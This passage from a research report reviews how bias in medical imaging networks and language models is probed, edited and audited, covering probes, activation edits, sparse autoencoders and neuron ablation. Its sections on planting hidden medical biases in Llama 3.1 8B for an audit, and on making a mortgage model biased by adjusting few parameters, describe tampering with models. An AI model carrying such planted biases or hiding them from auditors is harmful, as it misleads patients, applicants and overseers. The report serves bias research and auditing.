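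In the StylEx study, one of the experts chose which properties the panel would discuss, partly by how clear and physically plausible they looked, and the panel could not make sense of some of the changes it saw. The method is therefore more likely to identify cues that people can name. This weakness is particularly relevant to race, because Gichoya and colleagues' filtered images suggest that some of the important cues are invisible to radiologists. Lang and colleagues stress that StylEx generates hypotheses and was not designed to establish causes.

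*Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* (Fahad, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Khosravi and colleagues, who generated pelvic X-rays to highlight systematic differences between African American and White patients. Redrawing a whole X-ray as if the patient belonged to another race, as in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, also raises the problem of what to change.

Lang and colleagues did not measure how much of their classifier's accuracy the three properties explain. Gichoya and colleagues achieved an AUC of at most 0.65 from recorded characteristics, but more than 0.95 from the images. Image acquisition, bones and lungs must account for some of that difference, but their share is unknown. Much of the difference may come from fine texture that nobody has described.

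### Making race harder to recognise

It may be possible to weaken the cues without knowing what they are. Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, distorted X-rays before training models on them. They rotated the images by up to 90 degrees, slanted them, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size, and warped them as a fisheye lens would. They reasoned that signs of disease would survive these distortions better than subtle cues to race, age or sex.

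Networks became worse at recognising sex, age and race from distorted images, and diagnostic networks trained on such images learned fewer features related to these characteristics. The gaps in diagnostic error rates also shrank, by 22.22% between the sexes and 13.94% between age groups, but by only 5.45% between racial groups. A racial gap of 10 percentage points, for example, would fall to about 9.5. Either the distortions left most of the cues to race intact, or most of the racial gap had another cause.

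Sutariya and Petersen instead cropped the Boston X-rays, trained a network to diagnose diseases from them, froze it, and then trained a probe to read race from its activations. The probe's AUC was only 0.64, compared with 0.80 to 0.86 in a similar test of a diagnostic network by Banerjee and colleagues in 2021. The newer study also used only frontal images, one per patient, and mildly distorted them during training, all of which may have helped lower the AUC. Its test sample had similar numbers of each disease in every racial group, so the two results are not directly comparable.

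Cropping the images to a box around the lungs made no difference to race recognition on other X-rays from Boston. On X-rays from the Stanford collection CheXpert, it lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 and hardly affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything beyond a margin around the lungs lowered the AUC for race further, to 0.57, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis from 0.74 to 0.70.

Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can effectively reduce racial shortcuts, but their results for diagnosis support this only weakly. With cropping, the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 on the Stanford images and rose slightly, from 0.033 to 0.035, on the Boston ones. They also note that a network does not necessarily use race to diagnose just because race can be decoded from it.

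## Information a model holds and information it uses

Probes can show that a network's activations contain information about race. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers have to alter it and see whether the output changes.

### How a probe works

To train a probe, a researcher runs a finished model on patients who have stated their race and records the activations h at one layer. Only the probe learns from these, and the model's own parameters stay as they are. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of models, gives the formula for a linear probe as

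ŷ = g(Wh + b)

Training sets W and b, and g turns the total into a prediction of the patient's race.

A probe's high score on new patients still needs a baseline. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews evidence that probes can extract a good deal of information even from networks with random parameters. A flexible probe may also memorise its training examples. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang trained probes on randomly assigned labels as well as the real ones. Linear probes tended to do much better on the real labels, while for more complicated probes the difference was often small.

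Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained language models on data in which a grammatical property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read the property from the models' activations.

A probe can perfectly recover information that a model does not use. Suppose that a diagnostic network's last layer has two units. Let s be the severity of a patient's illness and r the patient's group, coded as +1 or −1. One unit computes s + r and the other computes s − r. The network adds the two units, so r cancels out and the output is 2s. A probe can instead subtract them to get 2r, which identifies the group every time.

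### Do disease detectors rely on race?

Gichoya and colleagues used a probe of this kind to argue that diagnostic networks risk using race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, repeated the test on several networks, including two that had never learned to detect disease. These are the probes' AUCs for recognising each group in the Stanford X-rays:

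| Network that supplied the activations | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detector trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease detector trained on White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Network with random parameters | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had never processed an X-ray, so it cannot have learned to use race in diagnosis. Its probe still predicted race as well as the others did. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary, but not sufficient, to show that a network uses race.

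They then looked for other evidence, first by balancing the test sets so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. Before this, the network wrongly labelled 23% of ill Black patients and 20% of ill White patients "no finding". Afterwards, the figure was 20% for both groups. The gap remained for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The network detected 77% of cases in White patients and 71% in Black patients on the original test set, and 78% and 72% on the balanced one.

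To see whether race was related to the remaining gap, the researchers trained a single network to predict disease, race and sex together. If race were useful for diagnosis, learning it explicitly might improve the diagnoses, but they were about as accurate as before. The researchers note that this could also happen if the ordinary disease detector already encoded race without being trained to. However, the combined network predicted race far better than a probe of the ordinary detector did, with an average AUC about 0.17 higher, so the ordinary detector encoded race less strongly.

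They also examined the main directions in which the combined network's activations varied. Disease appeared mostly in one direction and race in others at right angles to it. This is weak evidence that the network represented them separately, because the statistical method always produces directions at right angles. The racial groups hardly differed along the disease direction, which is stronger evidence. But in both networks, the final scores for pleural effusion differed between Black patients and the other groups. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the detectors used race but did not rule it out. They note that errors in the disease labels could also contribute to the gaps.

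### Larger gaps where probes do better

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in a study led by researchers at MIT, came closer to linking the information a model holds to the information it uses. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, they trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, varying the disease, the training method and the settings. They probed the networks for age, race and sex and compared the results with differences between groups in how often the networks missed illness.

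Networks that held more demographic information had larger gaps between groups. The correlation between a probe's success at recognising age and the gap between the oldest and youngest adults was 0.82 for "no finding". The corresponding correlations were 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a network may hold such information without using it, but they write in their abstract that the study confirms that medical imaging AI "leverages demographic shortcuts". The university's news story, Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, says more cautiously that the models "may be using" them.

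The caution is right, because the same correlation can arise among networks that don't use age. Suppose two networks estimate only how severe an illness looks, and flag anyone whose estimate is above 1. Among ill patients, severity averages 2 in older people and 1 in younger people, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The first network measures severity exactly. It misses 16% of the older patients and 50% of the younger ones, a gap of 34 points, and a probe can distinguish the age groups with an AUC of 0.76. The second network's estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 2, which reduce the gap to 17 points and the probe's AUC to 0.62. Age is easier to predict from the first network's estimates, and its gap is larger, although both networks respond only to severity.

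Yang and colleagues also tried removing the information. One of their methods trains the disease detector against a second network, which is trained to predict the patient's group from the detector's activations. On Boston patients, this reduced the gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy. But so did a method that gives more weight to the group with the worst results, so the reduction does not show that the removed information had caused the gaps. Both methods also retrain the whole network, which may change much else in it.

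Probe scores were still useful for choosing a network for other hospitals. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and attribute, networks with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Across 42 tests on outside data, picking the network that held the least demographic information led to smaller gaps, on average, than picking the one that was fairest in Boston.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a newer, more general model for chest X-rays held substantial information about race and had larger diagnostic gaps between demographic groups than radiologists did. This does not show that the information causes the gaps.

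### Editing the activations

A more direct test changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its parameters, and measures the effect on the output. In one early version, which Belinkov describes, Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the direction it relied on, and repeated this with new probes. They then measured how much worse the language model had become at its original task. Some properties that probes could read easily mattered little to the model's performance. But when Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's activations, the model became better at matching verbs to their subjects in difficult sentences, so the model did use what that probe detected.

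Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied this approach to race and gender in hiring. Their edit has four steps, which they carry out at every layer:

1. Run the model on texts about two groups, such as White and Black people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each component by its standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction u.
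3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction: b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. Replace every new activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

The product v·u, called the projection, measures how far v lies along u. If the two group averages lie at 3 and 1, the edit moves each candidate's activation to the midpoint, 2, whether it started at 3.4 or 0.7. The part of v at right angles to u stays the same. Karvonen and Marks edit race and gender together by subtracting one such term for each.

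Making the group averages equal guarantees only that a linear probe cannot separate the groups. Suppose that, along some direction, one group's activations are −1 half the time and +1 the other half, while the other group's are always 0. The averages are equal, but a later layer could still separate the groups by how far each activation is from zero.

### Hiring gaps under realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks gave language models real résumés from IT workers and asked whether to interview each candidate. They changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman and included one of four instructions against bias. With simple prompts, the open models they tested showed racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points.

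The gaps grew when the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, the location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Averaged over the four instructions, the largest gap in the study was 12 points. Whenever realistic details produced a gap, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

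The results were hard to predict from the prompt. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering made the racial gap disappear, but it returned when the prompt also told them to be highly selective. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

College affiliation produced a gap even without a revealing name. The researchers removed identifying details from the résumés and added membership in a college's "Alumni Tech Network". Candidates linked to historically Black Howard University or Morehouse College did better than those linked to predominantly White Georgetown or Emory. The gaps reached 7.6 points across this test and another that used a selective prompt about General Motors.

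The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to less than 1. Karvonen and Marks found the race and gender directions using a separate set of short, invented scenarios, so the edit carried over to real résumés, longer prompts and the college test. This also suggests that the models held information about race in simple situations where it had little effect on their decisions.

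The edit had side effects, which varied by model. The table shows the change in score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the share of candidates accepted under realistic prompts:

| Model | Change in MMLU score (points) | Accepted before edit | Accepted after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.1 | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.5 | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | −1.1 | 83.1% | 86.7% |
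| Gemma-3 12B | −3.7 | 53.5% | 67.0% |

With simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, acceptance rates changed by no more than 1.8 points.

### An edit that depends on the prompt

An earlier study had less success in carrying an edit from one prompt to another. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave two smaller models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, made-up university and job applications. They used a program to search for a "race subspace", a set of directions along which copying the activations from one applicant to another should change the answer in the same way as copying the name. For Gemma, they used 500 of 2,048 directions, and the copied activations gave the expected answer in up to 85% of test cases.

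Nguyen and Tan then replaced each applicant's activations in this subspace with the average across races. Before the edit, Gemma admitted 62% of White and 50% of Black applicants to university. Afterward it admitted 57.5% of White and 63% of Black applicants, so the gap shrank and reversed. Their measure of bias, based on how often the decision changes with race for the same qualifications, fell by 57% for admissions and 38% for hiring. For LLaMA, the measure fell by 32% for admissions, but the edit did not work for hiring.

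A control experiment shows why a smaller gap is not enough. When the researchers deleted 500 random directions instead, all racial bias disappeared, but only because Gemma rejected every applicant.

Editing the subspace found in university admissions also reduced bias in hiring. But when Nguyen and Tan wrote the same kind of admissions profile as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit cut the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, the edit reduced bias only slightly more than replacing the whole layer's activations with their average.

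It is unclear why the edit by Karvonen and Marks transferred so much better. They used larger models, looked for a single direction per attribute and edited every layer, while Nguyen and Tan edited hundreds of directions at one layer. Searching over so many directions may produce an edit that fits only the details of one prompt. The initial biases also differed, since Nguyen and Tan's model, Gemma 2B, favoured White applicants.

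### Stated identities that barely change the answers

A model can also hold detailed information about social groups that makes little difference to its answers, even when it is prompted to answer as a group member. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) studied this in Mistral-7B using US opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center. Each group combined two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18–29 and Democrat.

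Earlier work had shown that probes can read social groups' opinions from a model's activations. Robbani asked whether groups with similar survey answers also had similar activations. Robbani calls such an arrangement "faithful", meaning that it matches the survey, whereas this report usually uses the word for a match with the model's computation. The match was closest in individual attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words. For combinations of age and party, the correlation with the survey was about 0.6 after allowing for the choice of the best head. For race and religion, it was 0.2 to 0.3.

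Replacing the whole identity in the prompt hardly affected the model's answers. On average, it moved them towards the new group's real answers by about 0.004, compared with the model's typical error of 0.37. In one example, two age groups differed by 11 points in the survey, but the model's answer moved by only 1.7 points.

Robbani also copied activations from one identity to another at a single layer. The effect was clearest for combinations of race and political ideology, which were among the poorer matches with the survey. For age and party, which were among the best matches, the evidence was only suggestive. How well organised the activations were therefore did not show what the model used. The experiments covered one model and only six pairs of attributes. They also changed one layer at a time, so copies of the same information in other layers may have kept the answers stable.

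A user's stated identity can still affect other kinds of answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, told Llama 3.3 70B that the user belonged to one of 18 groups and then asked factual questions. Its accuracy differed by up to 3.8% between groups, although probes separated true from false answers about equally well for all of them (86–87%). The researchers conclude that identity affects how the model produces an answer but not its knowledge. The probe results show that the facts remained readable, but not where identity had its effect. The probe scores were also averaged over ten attention heads, which may have hidden some differences between groups.

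### Directions that carry more than race

When an edit removes a gap and leaves a model's other decisions largely intact, the model was probably using something in the edited direction. This is better evidence of use than a probe provides. But the researcher called the direction "race" because of the texts used to find it, and those texts may differ in other ways that the model detects.

Suppose a hiring model's activations record a candidate's race, r, and their family's wealth, w, each coded as +1 or −1. In the texts used to find the direction, the candidates' names always lead the model to assign r and w the same value. The difference between the group averages then points equally towards race and wealth, and the midpoint is 0. The edit turns both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), so the gap disappears whether the model's decisions depend on race or on wealth. But a candidate with r = 1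 and w = −1 is already at the midpoint along this direction, so the edit leaves their activations unchanged. An auditor could find out which property matters by comparing candidates who differ in only one of them.

The same problem affects the college results. Karvonen and Marks accept that a college can suggest prestige or region as well as race. They consider the edit their best evidence that race was involved, because it used a direction found from unrelated texts about race and greatly reduced the gap. This result makes a simple preference for certain colleges less likely, but it does not separate race from other things the model may associate with both the names and the colleges, such as having overcome disadvantage.

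The edit also seems to have changed more than the influence of race and gender. Karvonen and Marks attribute the shifts in acceptance rates under realistic prompts mainly to correcting bias. But if the edit had only raised everyone to the rate of the most favoured group, the average would have risen by roughly half the racial gap plus half the gender gap. Even if both gaps had been 12 points, the largest in the study, the rise would have been only 12 points, and the gender gaps were generally smaller than the racial ones. The acceptance rate for Gemma-3 12B rose by 13.5 points.

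## Looking for bias in the internal parts of language models

Karvonen and Marks had to choose race and gender before they could look for a matching direction in the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead splits a model's activations into thousands of units called latents without being given any concepts to look for, and people work out afterwards what each latent responds to. In principle, this could reveal links that nobody had suspected.

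### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a separate small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. *LangFIR* (2026) gives the usual formulas. For activations x, the SAE computes

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each number in f is the strength of one latent, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from the latents alone. There are usually far more latents than activations. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used 64 times as many. Training minimises

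error in rebuilding x + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The second part is a penalty that keeps most latents at zero for any piece of text. Other versions keep only the strongest few latents or set a threshold that a latent must pass.

Researchers hope that each latent will then stand for one concept, but the penalty can also merge concepts. Suppose a model represents two concepts along perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, and a text mentions both. Two separate latents add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single latent pointing halfway between them rebuilds the activations equally well and adds only √2, or about 1.41. If the concepts usually appear together in the SAE's training text, training may produce the shared latent, which will also fire at half strength when only one concept appears. So a latent that fires on two concepts does not prove that the model itself has merged them.

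SAEs also rebuild a model's activations imperfectly. In those that Marks and colleagues trained, the errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance. Anything the model does with that part will not show up in the latents.

### Labels and tests

A latent starts out as an unlabeled number. To label it, researchers typically show another language model some texts on which the latent fires strongly and some on which it doesn't, and ask it to describe the difference. They can then check whether a model given only the description can predict which new texts will make the latent fire.

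A label can pass this check and still mislead people about what a latent responds to in other kinds of text. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, looked up latents from Google's Gemma 2 models in Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. One was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it fired on heart valve replacements and tube changes. Another had a label about highway development but fired on medical terms such as "bypass". The labels fit the general text they were based on, but an auditor who searched the catalogue for surgery would have missed both latents. Ahsan and Wallace therefore wrote new labels based on hospital notes.

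To find out whether a latent affects the output, researchers set it to zero (ablation) or increase it (steering) and rebuild the activations. If m is some measure of the output, such as the log odds of the answer "yes", the effect of ablating a latent is

m(with the latent at zero) − m(normally)

Neither test confirms the label, because the latent may encode more than its label describes. Strong steering can also push activations far outside their normal range. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes steering as controlled damage to the model.

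### Removing a gender cue from a job classifier

Ablation worked well in an early test by Marks and colleagues. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using activations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could score equally well by learning the profession or the gender. Their method, called SHIFT, has four steps:

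1. Estimate how much each latent affects the classifier's output and keep those with the largest effects. These latents and the connections between them are called a circuit.
2. Have a person look at what each latent fires on and decide whether it is relevant to the job.
3. Set the irrelevant latents to zero. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives detectors of feminine pronouns as an example.
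4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on what remains.

The researchers tested the result on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. A classifier that ignores gender should match it only 50% of the time. The last column gives the accuracy for whichever group did worst, such as male nurses:

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
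| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Neurons removed instead of latents | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT did almost as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, even though the original training data contained nothing to separate gender from profession. But the conditions were favourable, because biographies are full of pronouns, and a pronoun is obviously irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. A reviewer would find it harder to judge whether a latent for postcodes or a particular writing style is relevant.

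A circuit that people can read may leave out much of what the model does. Marks and colleagues tested how Pythia matches verbs to subjects and found that fewer than 100 latents and error terms could explain most of its performance, while explaining even half took about 1,500 neurons, the network's own units. However, the circuit they labelled and described in detail had 86 parts and explained only 21% of the performance on its task.

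### A latent for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace tried a similar approach on race in healthcare. They ran Gemma 2 2B and 9B on the discharge summaries of patients who had described themselves as Black or White, recorded each latent's highest activation in each summary, and trained a probe to predict race from these values. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the best predictor was a latent that fired on the term "African-American". That latent alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one.

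This latent also fired on conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and on cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. The researchers found a latent with similar associations in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

They then gave the Gemma models 500 accounts of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Steering with the "Black" latent raised the share of "Yes" answers by 0.51 in the smaller model and 0.80 in the larger one. Steering with latents for White patients changed it by −0.01 and 0.09. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race.

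Ahsan and Wallace describe this as changing only the patient's race, but strengthening the latent may also strengthen whatever it encodes about gunshot wounds and arrests, which could raise the predicted risk for a patient of any race. The comparison with White patients is also uneven. In the middle layer, the researchers found only "white" latents that also fired on phrases such as "white blood cell", so they steered the model at a later layer for White patients.

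### Toy tasks and realistic ones

To see whether the latent could help reduce bias, Ahsan and Wallace first asked the models to invent patients with a given condition. They compared ablating the latent with simply adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes. The table gives the share of invented patients who were Black:

| Condition | No change | Ablation | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uterine fibroids (larger model) | 99% | 73% | 84% |
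| Cocaine abuse (smaller model) | 88% | 46% | 64% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy (smaller model) | 85% | 52% | 71% |

Ablation was clearly better here, but the advantage disappeared in more realistic tasks. The researchers took real hospital notes, added that the patient was African-American or White, and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. They also asked both models whether patients in a set of medical scenarios should get pain medication.

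In four of the five combinations of task and model, stating that the patient was Black raised the log odds of "yes" by 0.15 to 0.51. If the probability of "yes" started at 50%, these shifts would raise it to between 54% and 62%. In the fifth combination, the larger model became less likely to recommend pain medication for Black patients.

Ablating every latent with a label related to race made no difference in three of the five cases and reduced the gap by only 0.03 and 0.05 in the other two. Ablating such latents in five layers at once worked no better. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four cases but overcorrected in the fifth, which was about cocaine.

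Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex tasks, race may be spread across latents for clinical concepts. Removing those latents could make the model worse at medicine. An auditor would also have to decide whether a latent for, say, hypertension stood in for race, which is what the SAE was supposed to show. Information about race may also have reached other parts of the activations before the middle layer, where the ablations began.

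Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, could not trace race to particular latents. They gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a White applicant. The model treated both groups alike, but its activations for them differed, and the average difference grew until the second-to-last layer. When the researchers added a multiple of this difference to the activations at a sensitive layer, nearly all the decisions reversed. The effect was much stronger when they pushed White applicants towards the pattern for Black applicants than when they did the opposite. In Qwen 2.5, pushing Black applicants towards the pattern for White applicants had the stronger effect.

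These multiples ranged from 5 to 40 times the average difference. The experiment therefore shows that the model can respond to this direction, but not that it does so for ordinary applicants, since its decisions about them did not depend on the name. The result matters more to a bank worried about tampering or later retraining. The researchers also found that they could make the model consistently biased by adjusting fewer than 6,000 parameters in one layer.

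### Looking for the parts that cause bias

An auditor would not need neat labels if a bias depended on a few parts of the model that someone could find and switch off. Several recent studies have looked for such parts, and their results depend heavily on what else changes when researchers disable the parts.

Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026), in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for individual neurons. They gave three models prompts such as "[blank] are always too sensitive about things" and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the gap in probability between "Women" and "Men". They then silenced the neurons with the largest contributions, and tested the models on questions that did not contain enough information to answer. The correct response was "unknown", and the score for bias was

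(1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of stereotyped answers − 1)

where the share leaves out the "unknown" answers. They also gave the models a test of general ability:

| Model | Bias score before | Bias score after | General accuracy before | General accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.07 | 53.5% | 43.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.39 | 0.29 | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 57.1% | 52.7% |

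Llama's bias score fell by 85%, but its general ability also fell more than any other model's. A model that answers at random has a bias score of zero, because half of its answers other than "unknown" will fit the stereotype. Some of the improvement may therefore come from damage to the model. The bias neurons also differed between languages. No two of the four languages shared more than 31% of their bias neurons in any model, so an audit in English could miss most of the neurons that matter in Filipino.

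Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, studied hostility between groups through the connections between a model's components. Models tend to continue sentences about "we" more positively than sentences about "they". The researchers ranked connections by their estimated contribution to this difference, then replaced the activations passing along the top 1% with those from a prompt with a meaningless placeholder instead of a group.

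Replacing the top connections reduced the bias score by 3% in GPT-2 Small and 36% in Llama 3 8B, compared with 2% and 10% for the same number of random connections. The selected connections clearly matter more than most, but this is much weaker evidence that the bias is concentrated in a few places than the paper's other result. In that result, removing 1–5% of connections eliminated most of the *estimated* contribution to the bias, but the researchers had used the same estimates to choose the connections. Replacing the top connections also badly damaged the models' general language ability.

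The important connections can change even when developers retrain a model on unrelated text. After the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on the works of Shakespeare, only 2% of the 300 connections most important for positive statements about "we" were still in the top 300. An auditor who had mapped the important connections before the retraining would have to map them again.

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) examined how models infer race from indirect cues. They gave three models sentences from clinical notes that mentioned only a patient's language or country, and asked whether the patient was White, Black or Asian. Llama 3.1 8B classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Russian was the most common language among the White patients.

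The researchers looked for neurons in the last four layers that pushed the output towards words such as "Asian", and reversed their contribution. Llama then corrected about 80% of these errors. But the test included only White patients whom the model had called Asian, and the prompt allowed only three answers, so anything that stopped the model from writing "Asian" would have corrected many of the errors. The neurons evidently help to produce the word, but the experiment doesn't explain why a note about a Russian speaker led the model to write it.

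Reversing neurons for indirect cues, such as Chinese cities, had less effect, although in Llama those neurons were more active than the ones for explicit racial terms. Hu and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network can make up for the loss of an indirect cue. If they are right, indirect cues will be harder to switch off than explicit racial terms.

### Stereotypes without demographic words

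Removing a bias is less useful if the model also loses the ability to recognise social groups, which it may need for legitimate tasks such as translating names. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether bias can be separated from this ability in Gemma 2 9B. They asked the model to match names to a race or gender, which often has a correct answer, and to do the same for occupations, where a strong preference for one group suggests a stereotype. They measured stereotyping by how far the model's answers for each occupation were from an even split.

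The most successful method ablated the 100 latents in each layer with the largest estimated effect on the answers about names. For gender, this cut stereotyping by 6.1% and slightly improved the answers about names. For race, it cut stereotyping by 34.2% but also reduced accuracy on names by 2.1%. Another way of choosing latents preserved accuracy on names but could increase racial stereotyping by more than 95%.

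The race results also varied by occupation. Answers became more even for "engineer" and "developer" but less even for "janitor" and "carpenter". When the researchers applied the same method to the education different jobs require, the model answered "bachelor's degree" far too often, and its distance from official statistics grew by 75.5%.

The latents with the largest effects mostly fired on formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language, not on words for race or gender. Shan and Mueller think the model treats these as signs of competence, which it associates with some groups more than others. A person reviewing latents for SHIFT would probably have kept these latents because they look relevant to a job. This is a reason to doubt that searching for latents with demographic labels will uncover most stereotypes.

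### An audit with planted biases

None of these studies could check its explanation against a known answer. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, created models for which the answer was known by planting three biases in Llama 3.1 8B:

- Diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis, whatever the evidence.
- Recommend aggressive treatment for young patients.
- Recommend low doses for Asian patients.

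The researchers trained many versions of a language model on invented multiple-choice medical questions and kept 163 in which the bias was strong enough. Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, acted as the auditor. It received ten of a model's answers, could send more questions over 15 turns, and had to determine whether the model was biased and how. A third model graded the auditor's conclusions from 1 to 5.

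In some audits, the auditor could also use one of three internal tools. One listed the most active SAE latents, with labels based on clinical notes. Another, the Jacobian lens, listed words that the activations at each layer made more likely in the output. The third steered the model along a direction that the researchers had found by comparing honest and untruthful prompts.

The auditor did best on race and worst on age. All three tools helped on race, but steering lowered the average score on age by 0.21. One case shows how this could happen. A question mentioned that a patient was taking valproic acid, and the steered model invented a prescription for lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder. The auditor looked for a link between bipolar disorder and lithium and never tested the patient's age, and its score fell from 3.11 to 1.00. In a race audit, by contrast, the Jacobian lens listed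 "Asians" and "ethnicity" along with "dosage" and "minimal", and the score rose from 3.44 to 4.44.

The tools helped most with the bias that was already easiest to find. When the models gave a biased answer and explained it, their explanations mentioned race in 79% of cases, gender in 44% and age in 9%. A tool that helps only when the model has already mentioned race is less useful than its scores make it appear. The auditor may also have stopped too early when it had no internal tools, since it used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns.

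### How planted biases differ from natural ones

Planting a bias can change a model in ways that make it easier or harder to audit. Wang and colleagues describe a car-buying model that an earlier team had trained to answer only "yes" or "no". It no longer explained its decisions, so questioning it would seem less useful than questioning a normal model. Narrow training can also leave obvious traces in the activations, which makes tools that examine a model's internal parts look better than they would on a bias that arose naturally.

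Medical models with the same planted bias gave different results depending on how much of the original model's ability they had kept. The Jacobian lens revealed more about the racial bias in models with higher medical accuracy, but less about the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. This makes it hard to predict how well the lens would work on a model that nobody had tampered with.

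Wang and colleagues recommend making planted models more realistic by averaging their parameters with those of the original:

W = (1 − q) × W(original) + q × W(biased)

In one model with the age bias, setting q to 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before. As q fell across the tested range, medical accuracy recovered from 82% to 97% of its original level, but the bias became too weak once q dropped below about 0.7.

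A more realistic model may still contain an unrealistic bias. Each planted bias is a single rule that applies when a question states the patient's sex, age or race, whereas a natural bias probably builds up from many texts and cues, like the associations with cocaine, arrests and gunshot wounds that Ahsan and Wallace found. A tool that can pick out the word "Asian" may not detect that a model responds to a patient's address.

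### Reading neurons directly

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because they believed that individual neurons usually mix unrelated concepts. In a study by Marks and colleagues, human raters found SAE latents significantly easier to interpret than neurons. However, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits built directly from neurons are also sparse, meaning that relatively few neurons matter for a given behaviour.

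If those neurons are also easy to read, auditors may not need SAEs as often. Neurons are part of the model, so reading them directly introduces no reconstruction error and requires no second round of training that could merge two concepts. Auditors could check whether the model itself links Black patients with cocaine or whether the SAE put them together.

Even if each neuron had one clear function, its label would depend on the texts used to choose it. A neuron for replacing worn-out parts, for example, could fire on texts about both cars and heart valves. Information about race could also be spread over many neurons. Hu and colleagues found a neuron in Llama that makes Chinese surnames such as Li, Huang and Wang more likely in the output. Its function is easy to describe, but an auditor would have to run further tests to learn whether it affects a diagnosis.

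## Changed inputs and the reasons a model states

Counterfactual pairs, such as Gao and colleagues' matched profiles with Black and White names, let an auditor test whether a cue affects a model's decisions without looking inside the model. Many language models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If changing the cue changes the answer, the auditor can check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

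### Counting flips in both directions

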